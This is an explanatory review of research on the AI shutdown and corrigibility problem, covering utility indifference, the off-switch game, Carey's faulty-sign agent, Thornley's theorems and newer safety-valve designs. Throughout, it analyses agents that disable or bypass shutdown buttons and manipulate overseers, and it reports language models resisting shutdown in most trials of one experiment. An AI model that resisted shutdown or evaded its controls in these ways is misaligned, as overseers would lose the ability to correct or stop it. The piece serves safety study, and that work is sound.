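The same agent won't give up any expected utility to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and software that ignores the shutdown button would raise the value of normal operation from 10 to 10.1. Machines that keep running after someone presses the button are dangerous, so U_S would fall from 1 to −1,000. The adjustment f would then rise from 9 to 1,010.1, and the agent would expect 10.1 whether or not anyone pressed the button. It would therefore write the dangerous software for a gain of 0.1, no matter how low U_S fell.

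The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because f replaces its prospects after a press with its prospects without one. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds. In a larger setting, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

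This resembles the behavior of an agent that avoids smoking because smoking would be bad news, and Soares and colleagues think a better account of counterfactuals might fix it. They see no such fix for the construction software, because the term that stops the agent from resisting shutdown also compensates it for losing the ability to shut down.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identified conditions under which indifference succeeds. Among others, the agent's plans must leave the human vigilant, the agent must still be able to obey when the human gives the order, including through any agents it has built, and caution must have no downside. Indifference doesn't make the agent preserve these conditions.

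### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An indifferent agent has no reason to want correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot such a reason by making it unsure what a person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 6 on average, because they block the action when it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off when the person is rational, and is better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

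Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure of its action waits only if *e* is below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be mistaken than the robot is.

A slight error in the robot's model of the person can therefore make it stop deferring. Suppose the robot sees a 0.5% chance that its action is bad, and the person errs 0.1% of the time. The robot should wait. If it instead believes that the person errs 1% of the time, it disables the switch. By its own calculation it gains very little by doing so, but if it was overconfident about the action, the person can no longer use the switch to stop it.

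Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they model the person more realistically, as someone who errs less often when more is at stake. They don't think a robot should always defer, and give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer a toddler on board an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

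### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about the person's wishes only from the person's decision whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn about those wishes in other ways might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky calls the general problem "fully updated deference".

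Suppose an agent thinks three goals are equally likely to be right. The best outcome for each goal is worth 10 by that goal and 0 by the others. People know which goal is right but would achieve only 7 by themselves. If the agent has to choose now, guessing has an expected value of about 3.3, so it would rather shut down and leave things to people. But if it can keep running, study people until it knows the right goal and then pursue it, it expects 10. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

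This does no harm if the right goal is one of the three and the agent's way of learning leads to it. People want an off switch in case either condition fails. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. What people tell this AI can change which colour it picks, but not its plan to make paperclips.

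If designers made the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, it would also learn nothing from their decision to switch it off, and so would have no reason to defer to them. An agent that can't resolve its uncertainty acts on the average of the possible goals, which is in effect one fixed goal. If designers could specify a range of goals and a method of learning that reliably led to the right one, they would hardly need the agent to be corrigible.

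### One wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested this kind of deference by putting a programming error into the agent. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the faulty agent calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54.

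Both figures are above 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases, the agent has the error and θ is 1, so it loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average result, while the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects more from carrying on than from shutting down, whatever it believes about θ.

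The result improves if programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown button. The person recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the agent does otherwise. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can bypass the button, it will, because it expects people to sometimes press the button by mistake. The average is then negative again.

Carey then tried a simple form of utility indifference, in which an agent that reaches the button gets the same reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. If the detour is slightly worse than the direct route, the agent lets people shut it down. If the detour is slightly better, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour and may lose 50.

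Carey's example shows that an agent can be uncertain about θ and still be completely sure of a faulty formula containing θ. It doesn't show that every small numerical error is dangerous. The wrong sign is a small mistake in the code, but it makes the agent's estimate 54 when the true value is −50. If all the agent's estimates had been within 0.1 of the truth, its choice could have been at most 0.2 worse than the best one.

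Programmers could make the agent uncertain about the formula too. Carey replies that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no practical system could calculate that. Testing whether the agent predicts people's choices correctly isn't enough either. If it confuses a harmful action with the one people would choose, it may predict their choice perfectly and still always perform the harmful action. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the agent has some slight reason to keep even if the rest of its design is wrong.

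### The hard problem

An agent that is uncertain only about things its designers listed can't question whether the list is right. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that could. Like its programmers, it would believe that its design may contain errors and that people outside it are trying to correct them. It would treat an enormous estimated benefit from an action as a possible sign of a mistake, and ask those people before acting. It would also distrust its own prediction of their answer, so it would let them check for themselves.

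An agent that is uncertain about its goal but doesn't treat itself as possibly flawed averages over the possible goals and takes the action with the highest average value. If its programmers are its main source of information about the goal, a powerful enough agent might take them apart to learn all it can, then pursue the goal without them.

Yudkowsky compares the reasoning he wants to the Death in Damascus puzzle. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. As soon as the man decides that one city is safer, he has evidence that it isn't. A corrigible agent would likewise have to believe that its conclusions about its goal will be wrong, even after it has taken this belief into account. Unlike the man, it has a good option, which is to shut down. Yudkowsky offers the puzzle as a lead for research and hasn't worked out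 a design based on it.

Arbital suggests that the principle may be much simpler than a full account of human values, and that it might be the same for aliens building an AI. An agent could perhaps learn it by imagining that it is building another agent and might make mistakes, then asking how it would want that agent to treat it. But a principle that works well in a weak system may have unforeseen results in a stronger one, and it is hard to see how anybody could test for these in advance. Arbital therefore recommends it only as a second line of defence, behind specific safeguards such as a reliable off switch.

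### Does rough corrigibility improve itself?

Christiano's crater comparison, in which a roughly right agent moves towards the centre, also applies to agents that build other agents. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he considers an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately. The agent still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so when it builds another agent, it tries to build one that shares the overseer's preferences more closely. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a "basin of attraction".

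If each revision halves the agent's existing error and adds a new error of 0.01, the total settles near 0.02, whatever its starting value. If each revision instead makes the error 10% larger, an error of 0.01 grows past 1 after 49 revisions. Christiano expects something like the first case because the agent and its overseer are both trying to reduce the error.

Yudkowsky expects deference to be hard for an agent to learn and keep, since almost any goal gives it a reason not to defer. Other critics point out that trainers could keep an agent in the basin if they could detect every departure from corrigibility, but they can't measure motives well enough to do so. Some add that the agent has to be stable against every kind of error, which is less likely the more kinds there are. Defenders answer that the errors aren't independent, and that training changes an agent in relatively few ways.

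*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand what is wrong and fix it. On this view, errors shrink only if people notice them.

Manipulation is a difficult case because an AI might be able to talk anyone into anything within an hour. Christiano says that if an AI asked him whether it should change his values without his knowledge, he would say no. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and correct it if it had misunderstood him. That would catch an honest misunderstanding, but not an AI that gives false answers or doesn't recognise its own behaviour as manipulation. Christiano's argument is persuasive for faults that leave the agent honest and people able to judge, but much weaker for faults that damage the process of correction, because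 the agent might then move steadily towards the wrong target.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that explain why indifference to shutdown is so fragile. The first shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks one step ahead and that it has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

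The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Each short life can then tie with at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

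The third theorem concerns patience. On Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents are more useful, but they will give up more to interfere with the shutdown button.

A tie disappears if either option improves slightly, but some failures to prefer are sturdier. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be undecided if the lawyer's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind between lives of different lengths, while they keep ordinary preferences between lives of the same length. If resisting shutdown takes any effort, such an agent should then not resist. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips:

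| | Paperclips if shut down after step 1 | Paperclips if shut down after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is badly wrong.

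The design therefore tolerates large errors in the goal, but a small error in the agent's neutrality about length could lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose training produces an agent that gives this comparison 99% of the weight and expected paperclips the other 1%. If resisting still loses the agent one paperclip and changes the probabilities as in the table, the agent resists once the second step is worth more than 125 paperclips. Thornley's rule also doesn't determine what the agent does if it would take surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips after surviving.

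### What neutrality costs, and whether anyone needs it

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 1,000, an agent that is neutral about game length still chooses each half the time and averages about 500 coins. The experiments show that training can bring simple agents close to neutrality, but not how close an agent must be when the stakes are high.

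Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show a risk of catastrophe. His dog wants to eat things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. An agent may likewise prefer to stay on but change its mind when someone asks it to shut down, because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about what people want. Thornley would need a further argument that agents will care too little about people to shut down when asked. This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorems to catastrophe, but it depends on the agent giving the request its proper weight, which Carey's faulty agent fails to do.

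Thorstad reviews experiments on language models, which have had mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that asking for the next problem in a series would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad notes that resisting did no significant harm in this task, so the resistance is weak evidence about catastrophes. The results do show that a modest change in wording can determine whether a model complies.

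### Newer designs and small errors

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the original shutdown result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In its model, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophes give more than 0, and tampering with the reward gives more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that only maximises reward therefore has no reason to shut down. One remedy is to score obedience separately from the task and give it priority. Suppose obeying scores 1 and disobeying 0, the obedience score is multiplied by 100, and the task adds at most 1. The agent still obeys if its obedience scores are off by as much as 0.49. But if it mistakes a new way of blocking the off switch for obedience, that score is off by 1, and the priority gives no protection.

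*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty, which is meant to remove the advantage of actually preventing them. Agents learned such goals in two small grid worlds, and the method extends to new agents that they create. Because the method relies on these predictions, an agent that overestimates the reward from actions that happen to obstruct updates could still choose those actions.

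*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, which abandons the rule that an agent shouldn't seek shutdown. The shutdown button would be behind an inner barrier, with a stronger barrier around the whole system. An AI that became able to break through the inner barrier would press the button before it could do anything worse. According to an informal theorem, people would then never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. Every dangerous set of abilities must include a lesser set that is enough to reach the button, the AI's abilities must grow without large sudden jumps, the AI must press the button as soon as it can, and people must respond sensibly to a shutdown rather than simply switch the AI back on and continue as before. A modest jump in abilities does no harm if the AI is still too weak to escape the outer barrier,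 but a larger one could take it past both barriers at once.
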